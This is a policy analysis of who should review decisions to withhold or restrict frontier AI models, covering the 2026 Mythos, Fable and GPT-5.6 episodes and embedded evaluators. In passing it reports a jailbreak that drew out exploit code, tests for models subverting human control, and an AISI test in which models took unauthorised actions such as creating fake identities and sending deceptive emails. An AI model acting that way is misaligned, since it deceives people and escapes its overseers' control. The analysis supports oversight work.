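# Independent review of decisions to withhold or restrict frontier AI models

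## Access decisions and the question of who reviews them

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and the company that builds it is called its developer. Developers usually offer a new model to anyone who will pay, but sometimes they keep a finished model from general release (withholding) or give it only to selected organisations (a limited release). A government can also order or press a developer to do either. These are all access decisions, which determine who may use a model, when and on what terms. In an independent review, an institution outside the decision-maker (a review body) judges whether such a decision was justified. The United States has no institution created to do this.

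*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice of restricting access to AI models to 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages out of concern about disinformation. In 2026, models became far more capable, and the US government began making its own access decisions.

### The decisions of 2026

On April 7 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it had no plans to release the model generally because of the risk that it would be used for hacking. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave the model to eleven named launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build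 or maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had a comparable model. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

Three weeks later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which would have brought the total to around 120, according to AFP's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). Bloomberg reported the same, citing an unnamed administration official, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials were worried about security, and also that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve more companies without hindering the government's own use of the model. An Anthropic spokesperson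 replied in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) that "Compute is not a constraint." On June 2 the company expanded access to about 150 new organisations, more than in the plan the White House had opposed, after what Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes as weeks of collaboration with partners and the US government.

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of a newer model: Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had filters to block risky requests and went to the general public. Three days later, the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own staff, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for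 everyone. A US official confirmed that Commerce had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), an essay by a technology-policy specialist, traces the directive to a report from Amazon. In Rasser's account, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, and the company's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Amazon competes with Anthropic, but it is also a Glasswing partner and sells Claude through its cloud business, so its motives are hard to guess. Lutnick's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day,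 that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on June 30, reported that Amazon's technique had led Fable 5 to identify a number of vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The June 12 statement had not mentioned the exploit code. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit. If that is right, the jailbreak gave an attacker almost nothing new, but the test was run by the company whose model had been restricted. Anthropic added that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's institute for testing advanced models, agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, wrote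 in the opinion piece *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the institute was under instructions to stop publishing while the order took effect.

Accounts of the shutdown's length differ by a day because some count the 18 days until Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and others count the 19 until Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 on July 1. Some users already had Mythos 5 back by then. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the government cleared it on June 26 for more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, were still waiting for access when the controls ended.

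By then the government had also intervened before a release. On June 25, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners, the first such request to an American developer before a launch. OpenAI released the model to around 20 companies the next day. It had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected officials to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI objected in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) to the arrangement becoming "the long-term default". It made the model generally available on July 9, after further testing by CAISI.

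On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would pause the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. He also disclosed a delay in training the next model. Anthropic's shares jumped, and the news arrived while AI safety advocates were criticising the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

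### Three kinds of decision

When a developer restricts its own model, as Anthropic did in April and November, it holds nearly everything a reviewer would want to see, including the test results, the internal arguments and the list of those who asked for access. Customers have no general right to a product that a company chooses not to sell, so it is unclear who could complain. The company can also end the restriction whenever it likes.

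Governments restrict models by formal order or by pressure. The June 12 order left a signed and dated letter, but pressure may leave no record to review. When GPT-5.6 reached the public, a source told Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) that the administration had given OpenAI the green light. A White House official denied it: "No such permission is required or granted". On the official's account there was no government decision to review, while OpenAI maintained that it had limited the preview at the government's request. A body with power to review only formal orders would have missed this case. Executive Order 14409, signed on June 2, called for a voluntary testing framework, but the administration reportedly finalised it in August without publishing it, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing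 System*.

Decisions to refuse an applicant access are individually small, but they are likely to become the most numerous. Since October 6, security teams have been able to apply to Anthropic for one of three tiers of access to advanced hacking capabilities, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a model available only to organisations that pass the company's vetting. The company, officials, or both may be responsible for a refusal. Both played a part in the case of the 70 companies that Anthropic wanted to add in April. Anthropic had closed the model to the public, the White House objected to opening it further, and the companies had no forum in which to challenge either.

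### Why outside review

A company that sincerely fears misuse and a company that wants to keep a powerful tool among favoured customers would both announce a danger, close general access and pick their partners. AFP reported accusations that Anthropic was overhyping a technology it sells. The rise in its shares on November 30 is consistent with either motive, because investors may reward caution or the appearance of it.

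The motives behind government restrictions are just as ambiguous. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) infers that officials can use model reviews and export controls to discipline a company that will not comply, as well as for safety. Rasser does not base his case for reform on that suspicion. He argues that even if the government's technical evidence was sound, it needed a structured process in which someone tested it. His argument is stronger because it holds whatever the government's motives were.

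As Krikorian points out, outsiders could not establish even basic facts about the June order from public information. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, said that Anthropic had refused to patch the jailbreak. Anthropic described the flaw as trivial and common to other models. These accounts could both be true, contrary to what Krikorian writes, because a company that thought a flaw trivial might well decline to fix it.

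The Stimson Center doubts that restrictions deserve so much attention. It cites an estimate that openly downloadable models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months, so any restriction helps only briefly, and it would rather see the effort go into hardening software. It accepts, however, that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos. Someone still has to decide when a temporary restriction should end, and it isn't obvious that this should be the party that imposed it.

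Choosing the recipients is a separate problem because it is a political decision as well as a technical one. The first recipients of a model that finds vulnerabilities can repair their systems while everyone else stays exposed. Anthropic said it chose its partners on technical grounds, because their systems make up a very large share of what attackers can reach. That criterion is sensible, but it produced a list of launch partners with headquarters in the United States, and it puts the cybersecurity agency of a mid-sized country behind an American bank. Under a rule such as "credible defenders first", people would still dispute who counts as credible, and this is harder to decide when two factions claim to be a country's government or when an ally is becoming less democratic.

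The June 12 order restricted access by nationality, so users in allied countries lost both models overnight. RUSI expects such episodes to push governments towards building their own models or relying on open ones. The worry about computing power reported in April was more plainly political, since it concerned the government's priority for access rather than any danger from the model. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that firms become gatekeepers of strategic technology while their commercial incentives differ from public aims. Test results cannot resolve such conflicts, and a panel made up only of engineers would be equipped to review only the technical part of the decision.

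### What a review has to settle

A review of an access decision has to answer four questions:

- Is the danger real?
- Does the restriction reduce it?
- Is the restriction wider or longer than it needs to be?
- Did the decision-maker choose the recipients by stated criteria?

A model's danger depends on what a person could do with it that existing tools would not already let them do. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, starts from this "capability gain". It then scores how many kinds of attack the technique opens up, how much work is needed to turn it into a real attack, and how easily someone could discover it. Judging by Anthropic's evidence, Mythos Preview in April and the Amazon jailbreak in June would rate very differently on such a scale. A reviewer must also decide whether to judge a decision by the evidence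 available at the time or by what emerged later. On June 12 officials had a worrying report and little time. Two weeks later they had comparison tests, so a reviewer might find that the order was defensible on the first night but had become hard to defend by the second week.

Whether a restriction reduces the danger depends on what other models are available. Krikorian cites a simulated multi-step cyber-attack run by Britain's AI Security Institute, which GPT-5.5 completed in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three. Chinese developers released capable open models in the week of the June shutdown. Restricted models can also leak. In April Anthropic was investigating a report that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos. The reviewer has to weigh whatever the restriction achieves against what defenders lose. A single Firefox release fixed 271 bugs that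 Mythos Preview had found, though Mozilla had early access to the model and so an interest in keeping it. More than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. Still, a head start helps defenders only as far as they use it to make repairs, and of the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had disclosed to open-source projects by late May, maintainers had patched only 97.

The June shutdown is the clearest example of why the breadth of a restriction needs scrutiny. The government was concerned about one bypass technique, but two models were shut down worldwide. The eventual remedy was a new filter that, by Anthropic's figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but also refuses more harmless coding requests. Rasser proposes matching the response to the risk: a patch and monitoring for a narrow jailbreak, narrower access and closer logging for moderate risks, temporary restrictions for serious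 ones, and an emergency order only for an acute threat. If Anthropic did refuse to patch, as Sacks alleges, a harsher measure is easier to justify. The length of a restriction needs the same scrutiny. The November pause, for example, lasts until the filters improve, and Anthropic judges when they have.

Stated criteria for recipients were scarce all year. Glasswing had one loose criterion, that members maintain critical software, and by June new members also had to meet security requirements. For GPT-5.6, TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* found the government's eligibility criteria unclear. Lutnick's letter of June 26 opened Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", which an annex listed by name. An excluded firm cannot tell from a list of names whether to improve its security, wait or object.

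### Tests for a reviewer

Several existing kinds of institution could review these decisions: outside auditors, government AI institutes, licensing and ethics boards, standing oversight boards, ombudsmen, and the courts, where an Anthropic customer challenged the June order within two weeks. Five tests help compare them.

*Independence* concerns who appoints, pays and can dismiss the reviewers. They need to be independent of the developer and the government, since both make access decisions, and of rival developers, which may supply the evidence and gain from the result.

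*Expertise* means being able to reproduce a claimed jailbreak, run the same task on other models and judge whether a proposed fix works, all within days if a model is already offline. Judging the choice of who gets access also requires knowing how hospitals, banks and foreign governments depend on software.

*Access to confidential evidence* includes access to the model itself, its safeguards, unpatched vulnerabilities and, for government decisions, classified intelligence. According to RUSI, evaluators and developers have no shared understanding of what "sufficient" access would be, even for ordinary safety testing. A review body that sees only the evidence the decision-maker selects can check the reasoning behind a decision but cannot verify the facts it relies on.

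*Resistance to capture* is a body's ability to stay independent over time. Capture occurs when a reviewer comes to serve the interests of those it reviews. Politicisation is a similar failure, in which its findings follow the wishes of the government of the day. A body that starts out independent can slowly lose that independence through repeat contracts, staff who hope for jobs at the developers, or a budget that one official controls. Critics of a new agency expect this to happen. Rasser replies that in June a competitor's private report, which nobody independent had validated, set off a worldwide shutdown, and that a designed institution would be less exposed to such influence than a system without one. The comparison is fair for June, but it does not show that any particular design would stay independent for a decade.

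A reviewer's *authority* can range from publishing an opinion, through compelling documents and testimony, to overturning a decision, and it can vary with the kind of decision. The power to cancel a government order or make a developer reconsider an applicant is fairly easy to defend. It is much harder to justify forcing a company to release a model it believes is dangerous, because a reviewer's mistake could give attackers the model, and no later ruling would get it back.

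## Outside auditors and evaluators

There is a reasonable case for the simplest arrangement, which leaves access decisions with the developer. The developer knows the model best and already has the test results. It can also act at once. If it discovers a dangerous capability the night before a launch, it can cancel the launch without convening anybody. If the model later helps someone do harm, victims will sue the developer, while a reviewer who gave bad advice would lose little. Anthropic held this view even as it invited evaluators in, writing in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the safety of its models "remains our responsibility". OpenAI likewise uses outside assessments, alongside its own tests, to help inform its deployment decisions.

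The argument from liability is stronger for releases than for restrictions. A hospital would struggle to sue a developer for withholding a model that the hospital needed to repair its software. Legal risk therefore pushes developers towards caution, but does little to correct excessive caution or the choice of partners for commercial reasons.

### Checks inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body meant to restrain management. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. Under the design Anthropic published in 2023, they choose a growing share of its board, eventually a majority, but do not vote on individual releases. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns. Both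 bodies exist mainly to stop a company from releasing too much, and neither has a known procedure for outsiders who object to a company withholding or restricting a model.

Most developers have promised less than this in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks, the policies that set out how they will identify and limit catastrophic risks. It used 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. Low scores may be natural in a young field, but a company that matched the best score on every criterion would have reached 54%.

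The gap between the companies' combined best practices and the median score was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Stelling and colleagues found independent oversight "largely absent". The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, though Anthropic got 75% and three other companies got 25%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Most frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for steps as serious as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. The scores measure what companies wrote down, so actual practice may be better or worse. They also measure only whether a company does enough to limit risk, so a developer could get full marks while withholding a harmless model for years.

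### The case for outsiders

Much of the information needed to check a developer's claims is confidential, often for good reason, since describing a weak safeguard would help attackers. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose following accountancy, where an independent expert examines private material and publishes a conclusion that others can rely on. They point out that companies "checking their own homework" have a poor record in other industries. They also want private auditors so that the public does not depend entirely on governments for technical skill and speed. This reason for using private auditors has grown stronger for access decisions since they wrote in January 2026, because the US government has itself begun restricting models.

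Embedded evaluation goes further than testing a finished model from outside. According to Anthropic, evaluators with access comparable to an employee's can observe a model during training, follow decisions about how the company builds and deploys it, and question staff directly. Amodei has compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, argues in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that evaluators should try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims. It also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on decisions.

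### How it works at Anthropic

Anthropic picks its own evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, it listed expertise and independence among its requirements and said that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company. The same announcement introduced a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff now have company equipment, workspace, and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team.

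The team produces risk assessments, which METR publishes. Anthropic cannot veto the conclusions, as Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require METR to redact certain sensitive information. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the redactions in METR's November report make the work hard for others to verify.

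Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead work that includes red-teaming models (attacking them to find weaknesses), assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership in September, it said there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays Accenture for the work, though it has said publicly that pooled or government funding would be better.

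Anthropic can probably end any of these arrangements when it likes. Amodei presented embedding as a unilateral commitment by the company. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but it could keep that pledge without using METR. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges wrote a month before the company announced the terms, and the absence of a veto answers part of the complaint about independence, but not the objection about revocation. Unlike bank supervisors, whom banks must admit by law, METR has no legal right of access.

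### How it works at OpenAI

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on September 12 to give outside evaluators employee-level access. Later that month the company published four areas and seven principles for their work, including time for it to fix problems before evaluators publish them, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. On November 16 it named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has its own subject:

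- Apollo Research has six people inside the company for four months. They are testing four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not provoke such behaviour, that it has not happened during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.
- METR is examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It is looking for misbehaviour that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
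- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge how well OpenAI's internal tests catch problems such as deception.
- Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

Goodfire's role is the furthest from review. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, distinguishes assessments that check a company's safety claims from those that provide it with expertise or extra labor. Goodfire seems to be doing the second kind of work, which Mowshowitz (2026) likens to contracting in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Goodfire will publish some findings as the collaboration progresses.

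The other three are freer to contradict the company, but OpenAI decides what they see. It offers model checkpoints (versions saved during training), source code, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what it thinks each assessment needs. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI keeps for internal use, and can read the raw reasoning they write before answering. It can request more access, which OpenAI can grant or refuse. Transluce will publish what it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It takes no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs.

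Before Transluce publishes, OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Disputes go to a contact at OpenAI, then to executives and the Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce can also approach directly. The committee will receive the unredacted findings. This may be one of the pilot's more useful features, because directors who could delay a launch will have an account of the company's testing that management has not edited.

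Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers can therefore learn that information is missing without learning what it was. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

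These terms fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce wrote that its access is not comparable to an employee's, and researchers made the same complaint to NPR in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mowshowitz was glad the pilots were happening at all, since nobody had forced OpenAI to run them. OpenAI can let an awkward assessor's short term expire instead of dismissing the assessor. Transluce and OpenAI plan to begin a broader assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the second assessment.

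### A fuller system of audits

Brundage and colleagues want audits that depend less on the goodwill of the company under review. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of developers' safety and security claims, and evaluation of their systems and practices against relevant standards. Auditors would have deep and secure access to non-public information and would examine the whole organisation as well as its models, including how it makes safety decisions. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, information security and social harms such as addiction.

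Brundage and colleagues propose giving every audit one of four AI Assurance Levels to show how much confidence readers can place in it. At level 1, the best the industry had achieved when they wrote, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, the auditor sees more private information, examines the company more broadly and relies less on its word. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At level 4, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 were not yet technically or organisationally feasible in January 2026.

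Safety auditors mostly check whether a company is hiding a danger. Someone reviewing a decision to withhold a model would also have to check whether the company is exaggerating one, perhaps by sharing only its most alarming test results. A level 1 audit gives weak protection against this. A level 2 audit would be better because the auditor could look for the results the company left out.

Because AI systems change quickly, the proposal would also have each finding state its assumptions and lapse when they no longer held. Major events, such as a new release or a serious incident, would trigger a new review. This approach suits temporary restrictions well. If an auditor had found Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because no other available model had comparable hacking skills, the finding would have expired once such a model became available. None of the year's restrictions had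 such an expiry condition.

Brundage and colleagues propose keeping auditors honest through an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the accountants of listed companies in the United States. The new body would be a nonprofit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation for poor work, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Auditors would disclose financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when moving to or from the industry. Standard terms would make it harder for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. The body would have power only over auditors, so it could not make a developer act on a good audit. For that, the proposal relies on incentives such as government procurement rules and insurance.

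Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would probably gain business under such a system. This is a reason to scrutinise the claim that private firms should do the work, though staff at these organisations also know best where current access is inadequate.

Evaluators have also begun to set their own terms. More than 100 people, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask for independent evaluators with full editorial control, several organisations with different expertise, openness about methods and terms, protection from retaliation, and the same access as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments. METR's access at Anthropic comes close to this, but Transluce's at OpenAI does not. OpenAI also has the right to request the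 removal of "other non-public information", which goes beyond the few grounds for redaction the signatories would allow.

The letter cites the forum's AEF-1 standard, which sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, as an example of how to codify such demands. METR adopted it early, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states at the start that, except where noted, the companies' redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its pilot. So far the standard mostly helps readers see how much freedom an evaluator had, but the letter's signatories also want such conditions enforced.

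### What evaluators may ask

As far as companies and evaluators have described their agreements, evaluators are assigned to assess how risky a model is and how well the company controls it, but not whether a withheld model should be released or whether the developer chose its recipients fairly. Amodei defined the embedded evaluator's role as verifying that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, reporting incidents and helping to assess alignment. An evaluator could stretch "commitments" to cover the choice of Glasswing partners only if Anthropic had committed to a way of choosing them.

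The METR team at Anthropic has the best chance of learning why the company withheld a model, since embedded evaluators can follow deployment decisions and talk to the people who make them. It might also be able to publish an opinion, but the announced terms don't require one. Transluce is in a worse position because its agreement forbids it to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which include any model withheld from everyone outside the company. If Transluce found such a model harmless, it could tell only OpenAI and its oversight committee.

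Evaluators could do much to help answer the technical questions with little change to their role. In June the only published test of whether Amazon's jailbreak gave attackers anything new was Anthropic's own. An outside team with access to the same models could have repeated it. Evaluators could also measure whether a new filter blocks the attacks that prompted a restriction, which is similar to the safeguard testing Accenture has agreed to do.

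The length of a restriction is harder to audit. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies do not yet make structured safety claims that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Anthropic's November pause has this problem, since an auditor cannot check whether the misuse filters have improved enough without knowing how much improvement is enough. If Anthropic named the share of attacks that a filter must block, which it could do now without a new law or institution, METR or Accenture could report when the filter had reached that target.

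Auditors could check the choice of recipients in the same way. They could draw a sample of accepted and rejected applications for Anthropic's tiers of hacking capabilities and check whether staff applied the same requirements to each. Auditors in other fields routinely do this kind of work. But the applications contain other companies' security details, and even the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions let developers shield sensitive data belonging to customers and third parties. A sample also wouldn't help a particular applicant, who has no right to bring a complaint to METR or anyone else. And such an audit would test only whether Anthropic followed its criteria. A specialist in AI deception has no special authority on whether a bank should come before a foreign cybersecurity agency.

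Outside evaluators mostly cannot review government restrictions. A team inside Anthropic in June could have tested the jailbreak, but it would have had no right to see the Commerce Department's evidence or to ask why the order covered every foreign national. People in Washington might also have distrusted its findings, because critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to the effective altruism movement (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

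### A review without power to compel

In May 2026 METR published a review of one section of Anthropic's February Risk Report. The section argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR drew on non-public material from Anthropic and concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim.

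Much of the problem was a survey about how people used the model. METR thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had counted one missing response as a negative one. A larger gap in the argument was that it did not account for AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it, which could also contribute to a catastrophe.

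METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. It would probably have disagreed if it had had only Anthropic's evidence. A reviewer of a restriction would also need to judge the decision separately from the evidence given for it. Mythos Preview might have been as dangerous as Anthropic believed even if the published evidence was thin, and the government's June order might have rested on a real flaw and still been far too broad.

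The review had some effect. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report and prepared a second version of its assessment to cover the changes. That version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found the support inadequate. By then Opus 4.6 had been on the market for months, and METR could not suspend it or order a better survey.

METR was able to review Anthropic's argument as thoroughly as it did because Anthropic had put the argument in writing, shared private evidence and accepted public criticism. A developer could avoid such a review of a withheld model by declining to do any of the three. Even a developer that cooperated fully could concede every fault in its reasoning and still withhold the model.

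## Government AI institutes and a statutory agency

METR could fault Anthropic's argument but could not make the company act on the criticism. A legislature can give a public body that power by requiring developers to hand over models and documents, and fining those that refuse. Government reviewers can also use classified intelligence about who is trying to misuse a model, which private auditors see only if the government shares it. They also answer, at least indirectly, to voters, who are exposed to the risks of a release and lose out when a model is restricted. Some developers accept part of this case. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* cites an OpenAI executive who told Politico that no single lab should make such decisions alone, and that the company would push for mandatory government evaluations.

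Combining all these advantages in one institution is hard because the agencies with the best intelligence are the hardest for the public to question. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored one of the bills now before Congress, argued that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). So far the White House has given the leading role to the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects government networks.

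### What the institutes may do today

CAISI began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute and belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency that mostly writes technical standards. It has no legal power to demand a model. *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook* (Loesel, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have let it test their models before release since 2024, and that several other leading developers agreed to do the same in May 2026. Rasser counts more than 40 evaluations so far. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release but did not provide for public reporting of the tests.

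Britain's AISI is in a similar position. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which set it up as a research body rather than a regulator, and it relies on developers for access. That access can go well beyond what customers get. In July, AISI tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with internet access and with key filters against hacking switched off. Nolan reported that the models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including creating fake identities on the code-sharing site GitHub and sending deceptive emails. A reviewer of a restriction would want this kind of evidence because it shows what a model might do if its safeguards failed.

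Neither institute rules on who may use a model. Tests can show that a model finds vulnerabilities faster than its predecessor, or that a filter blocks a particular jailbreak, but whoever rules on access must also weigh the model's dangers against what hospitals and software maintainers lose without it, and decide whether a narrower measure would be enough. CAISI was involved before Commerce lifted the June order and before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 widely, but the government did not publish a decision in either case explaining what CAISI's work had contributed.

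Congress could strengthen the institute without giving it authority over access to models. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from earlier this year, would establish CAISI in statute, give it its own funding, and make it the government's technical authority on frontier AI. Developers would have to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks but would not need approval to release a model, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The draft would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would not have given Anthropic anyone to appeal to on June 12.

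### Executive Order 14409 and the unpublished framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the June shutdown. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to create a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The NSA director uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

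The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital left off the list of trusted partners could not rely on the order to challenge its exclusion.

Just Security points out that the 30-day period runs before release to the trusted partners, not before public release, as press reports often said. The order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so if the developer agreed, a model could stay with the government and a few favoured companies indefinitely. The Congressional Research Service is more concerned about what the scheme will miss, since developers can decline to take part and 30 days may be too short to find every danger. It adds that a federal store of sensitive model details would attract attackers.

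On August 4 officials presented the finished framework to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other large companies at the White House, and said they would not publish it. Outsiders know its contents only through people familiar with the briefing. According to Nolan, the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities that pose a national security risk, but one of these people said it did not clearly define either condition. Developers submit models that are nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies review them. During the review the models stay in high-security environments that keep detailed logs of who uses them and limit access even for the developer's employees.

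Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework. This gap is awkward because a government can order a company to switch off a hosted model but cannot recall downloaded copies. Some smaller developers dislike being left out, since customers may prefer models that seem to have government approval.

Companies that missed the briefing may not volunteer for a review they know so little about, people in the industry told Semafor. By September more than two dozen organisations, from Americans for Prosperity on the right to Public Citizen on the left, had asked the White House to release the framework. The nonprofit Protect Democracy had also sued for it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to Gold (2026) in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*.

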